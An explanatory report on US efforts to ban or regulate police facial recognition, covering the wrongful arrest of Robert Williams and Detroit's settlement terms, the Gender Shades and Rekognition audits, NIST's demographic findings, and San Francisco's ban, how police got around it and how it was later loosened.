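# Campaigns to ban police facial recognition and the 2020 corporate moratoria

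## How do police use facial recognition, and why did opponents want it banned?

Facial recognition is software that compares faces in images to establish or check who someone is. By 2020 American police forces had used it for about two decades, mostly to identify unknown people in photographs. From 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, led a campaign to stop police from using it, and AI researchers supplied much of the evidence. San Francisco passed the first city ban in May 2019. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would stop or pause sales of the technology to police, while a smaller company, Clearview AI, kept selling it to them.

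The campaign was mainly about identification, or one-to-many search, which compares a face with a database to find out whose it is. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Patrick Grother of NIST, the US government's measurement institute, has pointed out that when a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner has to try again, whereas a false match in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. Gender classification guesses a person's gender from their face without identifying them. It is relevant because *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known early study, tested gender classifiers, not police searches.

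### From photograph to arrest

King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, gives an unusually detailed account of a police search. King, a biometrics researcher, wrote it for the lawyers of Robert Williams, a man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested. A typical search runs like this:

1. An investigator chooses a picture of the unknown person, the probe image. Often it is a frame from a security camera.
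2. The software finds the face, resizes and enhances it, and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of its features.
3. The software compares that template with those of the gallery, the database of known faces. A gallery may hold only mugshots, or every driving-licence photo in a state.
4. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The highest scorers go onto a candidate list.
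5. An analyst looks through the list and may pick out one person, whose name goes to the detective as a lead.
6. The detective is supposed to find other evidence before seeking an arrest warrant.

The score is not the probability that two photos show the same person, and a score that indicates a good match in one company's algorithm may indicate a weak one in another's. Many systems show only candidates that score at or above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system matches images of two different people, but increases missed matches. Other systems have no threshold and always return a fixed number of candidates, all of them wrong if the culprit is not in the gallery.

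Larger galleries also produce more false matches. If an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, searching 49 million photos, the size of Michigan's gallery in 2019, would produce about 49 false matches.

Police make the searches described above after a crime, using a still image. In live scanning, cameras check everyone who walks past against a list of wanted or unwelcome people. Most people on the list are not among the passers-by.

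### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later the city's police sent three stills from the security video to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst chose one and ran the search. King estimated that the face in that still measured 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told King that the chance of a false match rises significantly below 35. The analyst recorded the image quality as "poor" and noted that features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline were obstructed or not visible.

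Two algorithms searched the gallery, and each returned 243 candidates. Williams ranked ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. The listed photo was from an expired licence, and neither algorithm returned his current licence photo, which was also in the gallery. A separate search of an FBI system found nobody. This was weak evidence that Williams was the thief, but the analyst picked him out by eye, and a supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it.

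According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the report that detectives received gave no similarity score and none of the other candidates, though it did warn in capitals that it was not probable cause to arrest. A detective then put Williams's current licence photo among five others and showed them to a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the same video. The complaint alleges that police had already told her of a facial recognition match, and that she compared the photos with a still she had brought. She chose Williams, and the warrant request called the search result a "hit" without mentioning that she was not an eyewitness.

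Police arrested Williams on his front lawn in January 2020, while his wife and daughters watched, and held him for 30 hours. The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) described the case as possibly the first known of its kind in the country. Williams recalled that he held the still next to his face in the interrogation room, and that one detective said to the other, "I guess the computer got it wrong." Nobody had checked his alibi. He was driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video from the car.

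The lineup only appeared to confirm the match independently. The software had searched 49 million photos for a face resembling the thief's, so a witness comparing that face with five fillers would naturally choose it. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the result a "rigged lineup".

### What Detroit agreed to

Williams sued in 2021. In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000, as Fortune (2024) reported, and accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets them out in full. The main ones are:

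- Police may search only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. Shoplifting does not qualify.
- They may search only with still images, including stills from video. Running the software on live or recorded video is forbidden, as is any use of it to surveil the public.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on any lead. The report must describe defects in the probe image and state how many other photos of the same person are in the database, which would have exposed the problem of Williams's current licence.
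- A lead plus a lineup identification is never enough for an arrest. Detectives need independent, reliable evidence, and they need some before they hold a lineup at all.
- The department must audit its earlier cases, back to 2017, and notify prosecutors of arrests that had no independent support.

The city may not weaken these terms before they expire in June 2028. James White, Detroit's police chief, told the Metro Times that the policy would serve as a "national best practice and model". He had been more worried in 2019, when as assistant chief he told a public hearing that false positives were "absolutely factual". Williams was mostly happy with the deal, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), but he had wanted the department to stop using the technology altogether.

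Detroit's experience gave some reason to doubt that rules would be enough. The city had already limited searches to violent crimes in 2019, yet officers carried out the warrant against Williams months later. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. The policy allowed searches for carjackings. The 2024 terms are stricter mainly because they govern what happens after the search.

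### Fifteen known cases

Police in the United States are known to have wrongfully arrested 15 people because of a false match, according to the ACLU's latest count, from June 2026, in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). Two months earlier, ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler had named 14. Most of the 14 were Black, and in at least seven cases a lineup followed the search, as in Detroit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine such arrests as of March 2026.

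Nobody has compared either figure with the number of searches that police ran, so neither is an error rate. Both are probably too low, because suspects often never learn that a search led police to them. For example, Yu and Wessler's list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024.

On 10 June 2026, the ACLU filed a suit on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber accused of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, police did not tell the court that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, or that number-plate readers had no record of Dillon's car nearby. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that in September the ACLU and the Innocence Project joined the existing suit of Jason Killinger,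 whom police in Reno, Nevada, arrested after a casino's system matched his face.

The ACLU also took up the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. It has not sued in her case, but it complained by letter to three Maryland police departments in April 2026, according to its *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*.

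Courts may now be moving towards the rule that Detroit accepted by contract. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's suit against a detective go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, and it leaves open how much corroboration is enough.

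### Two arguments that pull apart

One of the two arguments opponents make against police use is that the software makes mistakes, and more of them for some groups. Good evidence supports this. King and a colleague found in 2019 that algorithms gave higher similarity scores to pairs of African American faces than to pairs of white faces, even when the two photos showed different people. Using the same match threshold for everyone therefore produces more false matches among Black people. NIST's much larger study that year found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Darker skin is associated with higher false positive rates, though King could not establish that it was the only cause.

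Opponents also objected to the surveillance that facial recognition makes possible even when it is accurate. People cannot easily avoid showing their faces to cameras, and the ACLU of Ohio objects that the technology can identify them without their knowledge or consent. With enough cameras and a gallery of licence photos, a government could record who attended a protest or visited a clinic, and search old footage to trace anyone's movements. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for the ACLU in Michigan, made both arguments to The New York Times, describing facial recognition as a threat to privacy "when it works" and a racist threat when it doesn't.

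More accurate software spares innocent people from arrest, but it also makes mass tracking practical. Suppose cameras at a station check 100,000 passers-by a day against a watchlist. At one false alert per thousand faces, officers get 100 false alarms a day and soon stop responding. At one per million, they get one every ten days, and the system becomes worth running.

The software has also improved a great deal. Under ideal conditions, the best algorithms reach 99.99 per cent accuracy in NIST's tests on 12 million mugshots. Errors are still a concern because police may have only a dark frame from a shop camera. But better software and photos could address that concern, so the case for a permanent ban has to rest largely on surveillance.

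### Ban, moratorium or rules

A ban on police facial recognition has no end date, while a moratorium pauses its use for a set time or until a condition is met, such as the passage of a new law. Regulated use lets police keep running searches, subject to restrictions.

The ACLU wanted police to stop using facial recognition, and even in its summary of the Detroit settlement, which it negotiated, it called police use in any form "deeply problematic". In 2020 Amazon suspended its own sales to police for a year, and Microsoft suspended its sales until Congress passed a law. Clare Garvie, a lawyer at Georgetown University who had documented police misuse, argued that year for strict conditions: no low-quality probe images, and rigorous testing of the systems for accuracy and bias. Detroit's police favour regulated use, and Indiana has written a protection like Detroit's into state law.

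The case against bans starts with the purpose of a search, which police and vendors say is to produce a tip to be checked like any other. James Craig, Detroit's police chief when Williams was arrested, estimated that the software used by itself would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. Critics quote the figure as an admission that the software is unreliable. But a source of tips that is right once in 25 times can still be useful to an investigator with no other leads, provided that checking takes little effort and nobody is jailed on the tip alone.

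The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes bans, argues that searches produce leads in crimes that would otherwise go unsolved and help find missing people. It says a ban would give up these benefits to prevent misuse that rules could prevent. The Williams case fits this view rather well, because almost every step that put him in jail was a human decision that the Detroit rules now forbid, from using a blurry probe image to holding a lineup without an eyewitness.

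Opponents answer that police had rules and ignored them. The ACLU of Maryland notes that in most of the known cases, police made the arrest despite a warning not to treat the match as an identification. This is a strong argument against relying on printed warnings, but a weaker one against rules like Detroit's, which require a supervisor's signature and which a court can enforce. Audits and lawsuits will take some years to show whether police follow those rules. The two sides are further apart on surveillance. Detroit's rules forbid live scanning but leave the cameras and the gallery in place, and the city can propose looser rules after June 2028.

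## How did the ACLU and AI researchers build a case against Amazon?

Amazon released Rekognition, a cloud service for analysing images and video that includes face comparison, in 2016. Amazon listed the city of Orlando, Florida, and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, among its customers. The ACLU requested records from both and, in May 2018, after a six-month investigation, released their emails with the company. The ACLU of Northern California announced the release in *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*.

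Washington County had built a gallery of at least 300,000 mugshots and an app that let deputies search it, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*. In Orlando, Amazon said, the software was searching live footage from cameras "all over the city" for people of interest. Amazon had also promised Orlando free consulting. Washington County had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Amazon and later cited it when withholding documents from the ACLU. One county employee had warned in an email that the ACLU might see "the government getting in bed with big data". Neither agency could produce records of a public discussion beforehand, or of rules protecting people's rights.

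### Appeals to Amazon

The ACLU and about three dozen other groups wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, demanding that the company stop selling Rekognition to governments. By mid-June, nearly 70 organisations had signed a coalition letter and more than 150,000 people had signed a petition, according to the page accompanying the ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018). In that letter, 19 shareholders warned that sales could hurt the share price and might spread to authoritarian governments.

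Gray (2018), in *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*, reported that Amazon's employees also wrote to Bezos, asking him to end those sales. They also wanted Amazon to stop hosting Palantir, a data-mining company that worked with immigration enforcement. An anonymous employee quoted in The Sociable's *'450 Amazon employees tell Bezos to kick Palantir off AWS'* said the letter had over 450 signatures.

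Academics argued in an open letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Amazon Employees*, that even a highly accurate identification system would be a grave threat to society. Amazon had said that it knew of no police misuse of Rekognition, but the academics replied that they were not aware of any adequate system for reporting it.

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rejected the demands. He thought it was wrong to ban a promising technology because bad actors might abuse it. Google, by contrast, said in December 2018 that it would not sell a face surveillance product while the dangers remained unresolved.

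Shareholders then put forward two non-binding proposals on Rekognition. Amazon tried to keep them off the ballot, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, required a vote, as CNN (2019) reported. One proposal would have stopped government sales unless an outside evaluation found that Rekognition did not contribute to rights violations. It won 2.4 per cent of the vote in May 2019, according to BBC News' *Amazon defeated Rekognition revolt by a large margin*. The other, which called for an independent study of the risks, won 27.5 per cent, more than ten times as much.

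### What Gender Shades tested

Some of that evidence grew out of an art installation that Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was building with face-tracking software. The software often failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, later tested commercial software systematically in *Gender Shades*.

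Buolamwini and Gebru first needed better test photos. In two existing collections, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people were light-skinned, so a system could fail on most dark-skinned faces and still score well. They gathered photos of 1,270 parliamentarians, more evenly split by sex and skin type, and worked with a dermatologic surgeon to rate each person's skin on a six-point scale. In May 2017 they ran the photos through gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii.

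Microsoft's classifier was wrong for 20.8 per cent of women in the darker half of the skin-tone scale, Face++'s for 34.5 per cent and IBM's for 34.7 per cent. None was wrong for more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* adds that two of the systems had error rates above 46 per cent for women with the darkest skin, barely better than random guessing.

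Buolamwini and Gebru planned the release of these results as part of their study's design. They proceeded much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw, who usually tell the maker privately, allow some time for a fix and then publish. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them. The results naming the companies became public on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside her own. Naming several competitors at once also put pressure on each of them, since a company that didn't improve its product would look worse if another did.

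### The follow-up that included Amazon

In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, then an undergraduate, repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019). Like the first test, it was an algorithmic audit, an outside test that compares a system's outputs across groups of people. They used the same photos and added Kairos, a small face recognition firm, and Amazon, which they included because police were using Rekognition. The table gives the gap in error rates between the groups that each system classified worst and best.

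| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Amazon's classifier misidentified the gender of 31.37 per cent of darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Its results closely resembled those of the other companies a year earlier.

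Raji and Buolamwini concluded that naming companies had pushed them to improve. This is plausible, since all three named companies released new versions within seven months. But IBM's Ruchir Puri told MIT News that the company had already been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. There are also no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so it is unknown how fast companies improved when no audit had named them.

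The scoring rules strongly affected the reported error rates. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, against the 16.97 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Amazon soon made a similar argument about confidence thresholds in face matching.

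### Twenty-eight members of Congress

In July 2018 the ACLU ran a $12.33 test of how well Amazon's Rekognition identified people. It used the software to build a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos, then searched it for matches to photos of every sitting member of Congress, leaving the confidence threshold at Amazon's default of 80 per cent. The software matched 28 members with photos of other people (Snow 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

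The error rate looks very different depending on what one divides by:

- **Per person:** 28 of 535 members, or 5.2 per cent, had a false match.
- **Per comparison:** 535 photos against 25,000 makes about 13.4 million comparisons, so counting one false match for each of the 28 members gives one in roughly 478,000.

Both figures are correct, but the second can be applied to databases of other sizes. At that rate, searches of Washington County's 300,000 mugshots would produce an average of 63 false matches per 100 searches.

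Snow also reported that nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. This means the software falsely matched about 11 of the 107 members of colour (10.3 per cent) and 17 of the other 428 (4.0 per cent), a rate 2.6 times as high for members of colour. If race made no difference, an imbalance this large would appear in only one or two tests out of a hundred. But the ratio is very uncertain with so few people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.2 to 5.4.

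The gallery may also explain some of the gap. American mugshot collections generally contain a disproportionate number of Black people, and the software is more likely to confuse people who resemble each other. This would be a reason to doubt that the algorithm alone was responsible, but police galleries have the same imbalance, so police searches could produce the same gap.

### Does a higher threshold solve the problem?

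Wood replied within a day. In a post excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), he wrote that the 80 per cent default was fine for general use but wrong for public safety, where Amazon recommended 99 per cent. He said Amazon had rerun the test at 99 per cent with a gallery of about 850,000 faces, more than 30 times as many as the ACLU had used, and found no false matches.

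Amazon's test is good evidence that the threshold matters a great deal. If the company searched with all 535 photos, it made around 455 million comparisons without an error. The ACLU's result is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform for a police force that follows Amazon's advice.

A test at 80 per cent confidence is more relevant to police forces that keep Amazon's default setting than to those that raise it to 99 per cent, which the company recommended but did not require. Amazon's advice was also inconsistent. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a company spokesperson who recommended 95 per cent or higher for police.

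Police also do not always want a strict cut-off. An investigator with a poor photo and no other leads may prefer a long list of weak matches to no matches at all. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, which used software other than Amazon's, returned hundreds of candidates.

A high threshold can cause a system to miss true matches, and Amazon's result of zero false matches does not measure how often that happens. A system that never reported a match would also have no false matches. To measure misses, NIST searches for people known to be in the gallery and counts how often the right person fails to appear at or above the threshold. A 99 per cent threshold may miss few people when the search image is a clear official portrait, but it could miss many when the image is a dark frame from a shop camera, which would tempt officers to lower the threshold.

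Researchers are still looking for a better test than a score threshold. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that agreement on the top-ranked identity predicts whether a person is in the gallery better than the score does.

### Can gender errors tell us about false matches?

Amazon raised a second objection when Raji and Buolamwini's audit came out in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood pointed out that gender classification is facial analysis, while police use facial recognition. He said the two have completely different underlying technology and training data.

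Wood also complained that the auditors had used an outdated version of Rekognition, from before a major update in November 2018. Amazon had tested the updated version on more than 12,000 photos, covering 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. That result does not contradict the audit, because the audit tested an older version and grouped people by skin type and gender together.

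In *Note to Press* (2019), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation agreed that some systems did worse on darker and female faces, but called the study misleading because it ignored the software's confidence level for each guess.

Buolamwini told Congress that Amazon had made false claims about her work, including that she had not disclosed her methods. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she noted that her thesis had been public since 2017 and that IBM and Microsoft had built comparable tests from the published description.

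Other researchers defended Buolamwini in an open letter in April 2019, which also called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. At least 25 had signed it on the day of its release, according to Metz and Singer in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*. By late June, when Buolamwini testified, it had over 70 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS.

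The letter's signatories disputed Wood's claim that face recognition and facial analysis were completely different. They argued that many researchers regard the two as closely related and that developers can use face recognition data to train facial analysis, so bias in one was "cause for concern in the other". VentureBeat reported that the signatories also worried about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer too much, and about the lack of any law or required standard for police use.

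Amazon was right that it was wrong to quote a 31 per cent error rate in guessing gender as a 31 per cent rate of false matches. But the result did give a reason to check, as the researchers said. Arguments about shared technology could not establish whether Rekognition had a gap in false matches, or how large it was, so somebody had to test identification on a large scale.

### What NIST found

NIST published such a test in December 2019. It ran 189 algorithms, representing most of the industry, on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. According to NIST, no earlier study had examined demographic differences in one-to-many searching. Until then, the campaign's main evidence about race and police-style searches had been the ACLU's 28 false matches. San Francisco passed its ban before the NIST test was published.

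The results supported the researchers' suspicion. NIST found large differences between groups in false positives for face matching, so the problem was not confined to guessing gender. False positive rates were regularly highest among African American women, the same broad group on which the gender classifiers had done worst. But the size of the differences depended heavily on the algorithm, so neither buyers nor companies could assume that a particular product had the problem or was free of it.

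NIST's study did not resolve the dispute over Amazon's Rekognition because it did not test the software. Wood had written that customers could not download Rekognition to test it outside AWS, and had offered to work with NIST on a suitable test.

These numbers are now out of date. The software was improving quickly even before the audits. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) cites NIST's finding that search accuracy improved 20-fold between 2014 and 2018, and reports that NIST has evaluated more than 400 algorithms. The table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, is a far better guide to a current product than anything from 2018. It shows how individual algorithms' error rates in one-to-one matching vary by age, sex and race.

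The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2026, however, that these systems still make more errors on Black people, women, East Asians and older people. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* cites a 2026 conference paper by Kevin Bowyer and colleagues, which found that accuracy falls and demographic disparities grow when both the probe image and the gallery are of low quality. A good score on mugshots may therefore understate the disparity in searches that use security camera frames.

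### The auditors' own doubts

By early 2020, some of the researchers behind the audits were worried about what they had encouraged. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered, on photos of 80 celebrities. In October 2019, Amazon's gender classifier was right 99.75 per cent of the time, with a gap of half a percentage point between its best and worst groups. Microsoft's gap was smaller, and Clarifai's was 19.1 points.

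Amazon's gap was 31 points on parliamentary portraits and half a point on celebrity photos, but these are different tests, so the gap did not necessarily shrink by that much. Microsoft and Amazon both did much worse at guessing age, which the earlier audits had not covered, with gaps of about 29 points between groups. Raji and colleagues suggested that companies may fix only what auditors publicly test, but acknowledged that uneven ages in the photo set could account for part of the age result.

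Raji and colleagues also worried about how companies might fix software that does badly on dark-skinned faces. The obvious remedy is to train it on more of them, but collecting those faces can violate the privacy of the people the audits were meant to protect. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces using photos from the image-sharing site Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to take part in facial recognition research. Raji and colleagues also cited a start-up's deal with Zimbabwe's government to harvest millions of citizens' faces.

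Publicity could also make later audits harder. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall. Outside researchers could no longer easily test the products, though business customers might still be using them.

Raji and colleagues still saw a use for audits. They argued that a bad result can justify halting a system's use, but a good one cannot justify deploying it, because an accuracy test does not establish whether anyone should use the system for that purpose at all. Several bills at the time, or their accompanying memos, instead proposed making accreditation of the technology or a moratorium conditional on audit results. Under such a moratorium, a company could win back its police customers by improving its score.

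## What did San Francisco and other cities ban, and have the bans held?

San Francisco's ban applied regardless of how well the software performed, so no company could escape it by scoring better in an audit. The ban is still in the city's code as of December 2026, but police evaded it at least four times in its first two years, and voters and supervisors have since loosened the surveillance law around it. New Orleans and Virginia went further and let their police use facial recognition again.

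### How San Francisco's ban passed

*San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's law to an error by an automatic number-plate reader. The reader wrongly flagged Denise Green's Lexus as stolen, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits and began to review its surveillance policy. Aaron Peskin of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, sponsored the resulting Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, and ACLU lawyer Matt Cagle helped draft it.

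About 25 groups backed San Francisco's bill. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists racial justice, immigrant and homeless people's organisations among them, along with the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power.

The supervisors approved the bill 8 to 1 on 14 May 2019. They barely discussed its facial recognition ban and spent the session on the burdens that its other rules might place on police, transit and other agencies, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, cast the only vote against it. PBS's *San Francisco bans use of facial recognition technology by police* (2019) reported that she called the bill well-intentioned but said it could compromise public safety. She told colleagues,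 "I worry about politicizing these decisions." Amendments had not settled her concerns, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019).

A revised version passed 10-1 on 4 June, with Stefani again opposed. Mayor London Breed let it become law without her signature, and it took effect on 15 July.

### What the law covered

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) made it unlawful for any city department "to obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information obtained from it. Without the ban on information, officers could have asked another force to run their searches. The code's definition of facial recognition includes identification and verification, but not gender classification.

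The law left several things alone:

- **Federal facilities.** The ban does not apply to federally regulated parts of the airport and port, and a city cannot forbid federal agents to use the technology.
- **Businesses and residents.** A shop may scan its customers' faces.
- **The district attorney and the sheriff.** Either can claim an exemption for investigations and prosecutions by certifying in writing that a technology is necessary. The supervisors may hold a hearing about it, but the law gives them no veto.
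- **Accidental receipt.** A department does not break the law if it receives a match that it did not request, provided it logs the fact in its annual report.

Under the last exception, if a shop runs its own search and sends the police a name, officers can apparently use it as long as they did not ask for it.

The law set up an approval process for other surveillance technology, such as number-plate readers. A department had to write a report on the technology's cost and its likely effects on civil liberties. A city technology committee then drafted a policy for its use and held a public hearing. The supervisors voted on the policy, and were to approve it only if the benefits outweighed the costs and the technology would not have a disparate impact on any community. Departments could keep using equipment they already owned while they waited for a vote.

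This part of the law resembles a model surveillance oversight ordinance that the ACLU had promoted since 2016 under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance. The model requires police to get elected officials' approval, after a public hearing, before they buy or use surveillance technology, and to report each year on how they used it. It also lets residents sue if police ignore the rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared San Francisco's process with laws in Oakland and Berkeley and stressed that the process gave the public notice and a chance to be heard.

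An oversight ordinance alone does not stop police from using facial recognition, because the council can approve it. San Francisco's innovation was to add a ban, so that police could not ask for approval. Mehrotra reported that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which prefers rules to bans, objected to the ban.

### The bans that followed

Somerville, Massachusetts, banned city use of facial recognition in June 2019, and Oakland's council voted for a ban in July. Boston followed in June 2020, Portland, Oregon, in September 2020 and Minneapolis in February 2021. All five bans apply to city departments, including the police, but not to the FBI or other federal agencies operating in those cities.

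The exemptions differ more. Boston's police may use evidence from another agency's facial recognition search in a specific criminal case if nobody in city government requested the search. Minneapolis lets departments ask the council for an exception. Portland allows city staff to unlock their devices with their faces.

Residents mostly have to enforce the bans themselves, and they can act only on violations they discover. In San Francisco, they must notify the city and give it 30 days to correct the problem before suing. If they win, a court can order the city to comply and pay their legal fees, but the ordinance provides no damages. These remedies work much better against a continuing violation, such as a camera system the city can switch off, than against a single search, which can't be undone.

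Portland passed a second ordinance, which forbids private businesses to use facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. A person whose face a business scans illegally can sue for $1,000 for each day of the violation, or for actual damages if they are higher. Amazon spent $24,000 lobbying the city before the vote. The company had already paused police sales that June, so the ordinance on businesses probably threatened it more than the one on police, because the business ordinance closed a local market for Rekognition and restricted what Amazon could do in any shop it opened there. The council passed both ordinances unanimously.

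Baltimore's 2021 ban, unlike San Francisco's, covered businesses and exempted the police, whom the state then controlled. It also applied to most city agencies, and it expired at the end of 2022. King County, which includes Seattle, barred its sheriff and other departments from using facial recognition in 2021.

States have mostly set conditions or time limits. In 2020, Vermont banned police use until its legislature authorised it, and later made an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. Maine's 2021 law lets police request searches from the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau when investigating serious crimes. California's three-year ban on facial recognition on police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023.

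### Searches by other agencies

Police in San Francisco soon did what the second half of the ban was meant to prevent. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the supervisors that two officers had asked outside agencies to run searches:

| Date of request | Crime | Agency asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2020 | Robbery | Regional intelligence centre | No match |
| 28 May 2020 | A robbery and a separate assault | Regional intelligence centre | No match |
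| 17 June 2021 | Stabbing | Regional intelligence centre | No match |
| 23 June 2021 | The same stabbing | Daly City police | No match |

The department counted four requests. The second covered two crimes, which may be why others count five. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*, summarising a May 2024 Washington Post investigation, reports at least five attempts. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* says police admitted to six.

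Ignorance of the law may explain the 2020 requests, since the department held its first training on it that September, 14 months after it took effect. Ignorance is a poor excuse for the 2021 requests, because in January the department had sent every member a bulletin stating that officers could not obtain facial recognition results from city or outside agencies. The department's internal affairs division investigated the first officer, and the city's police accountability agency investigated the second.

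These known violations also brought the police no benefit, since all four or five searches failed, though that is far too few to show that the technology is useless. In the stabbing case, police found their suspect after an officer recognised him from an alert the department had circulated.

In July 2024 the non-profit Secure Justice sued San Francisco, alleging that police had broken the ban many times through neighbouring agencies and left several instances out of their annual reports (KALW, 2024). The suit was still going in mid-2026, according to the group's director, Brian Hofer, in *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*, a 48 Hills article strongly critical of the city. The official count of violations comes from the police department that committed them, and it is a minimum until a court rules.

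The Post also found that police in Austin, Texas, another city that had banned the technology, made 13 requests to a neighbouring department. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told the newspaper, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

These cases show that police can get around any city ban with one email to an agency a few miles away that can legally own the software. But they don't show that the bans had no effect. A handful of known searches over several years is very few for a large police force, and a ban also prevents a city from connecting the software to its own cameras, which opponents feared most. There would have to be a great many hidden searches to cancel out these effects, and nobody outside the police knows how many there were.

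### How San Francisco loosened its law

The city has amended the law three times since it took effect.

| Date | Vote | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Supervisors, 11-0 | Departments may own devices with built-in facial recognition if they do not use it; nobody can sue over a violation that the city corrects within 30 days of notice |
| March 2024 | City voters approved Proposition E | Police may use new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy; police cameras and drones can be exempt |
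| December 2024 | Supervisors, 10-0 | Departments write their own surveillance policies; after a first report, they report every two years |

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors first amended the ban because a strict ban on possessing the technology would have covered any work phone that unlocks with a face. But the Board also narrowed the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this might let officers use the results of a search on another agency's computer, which the original wording plainly forbade. The police did not read it that way in their 2021 bulletin, but a court may have to decide what it means.

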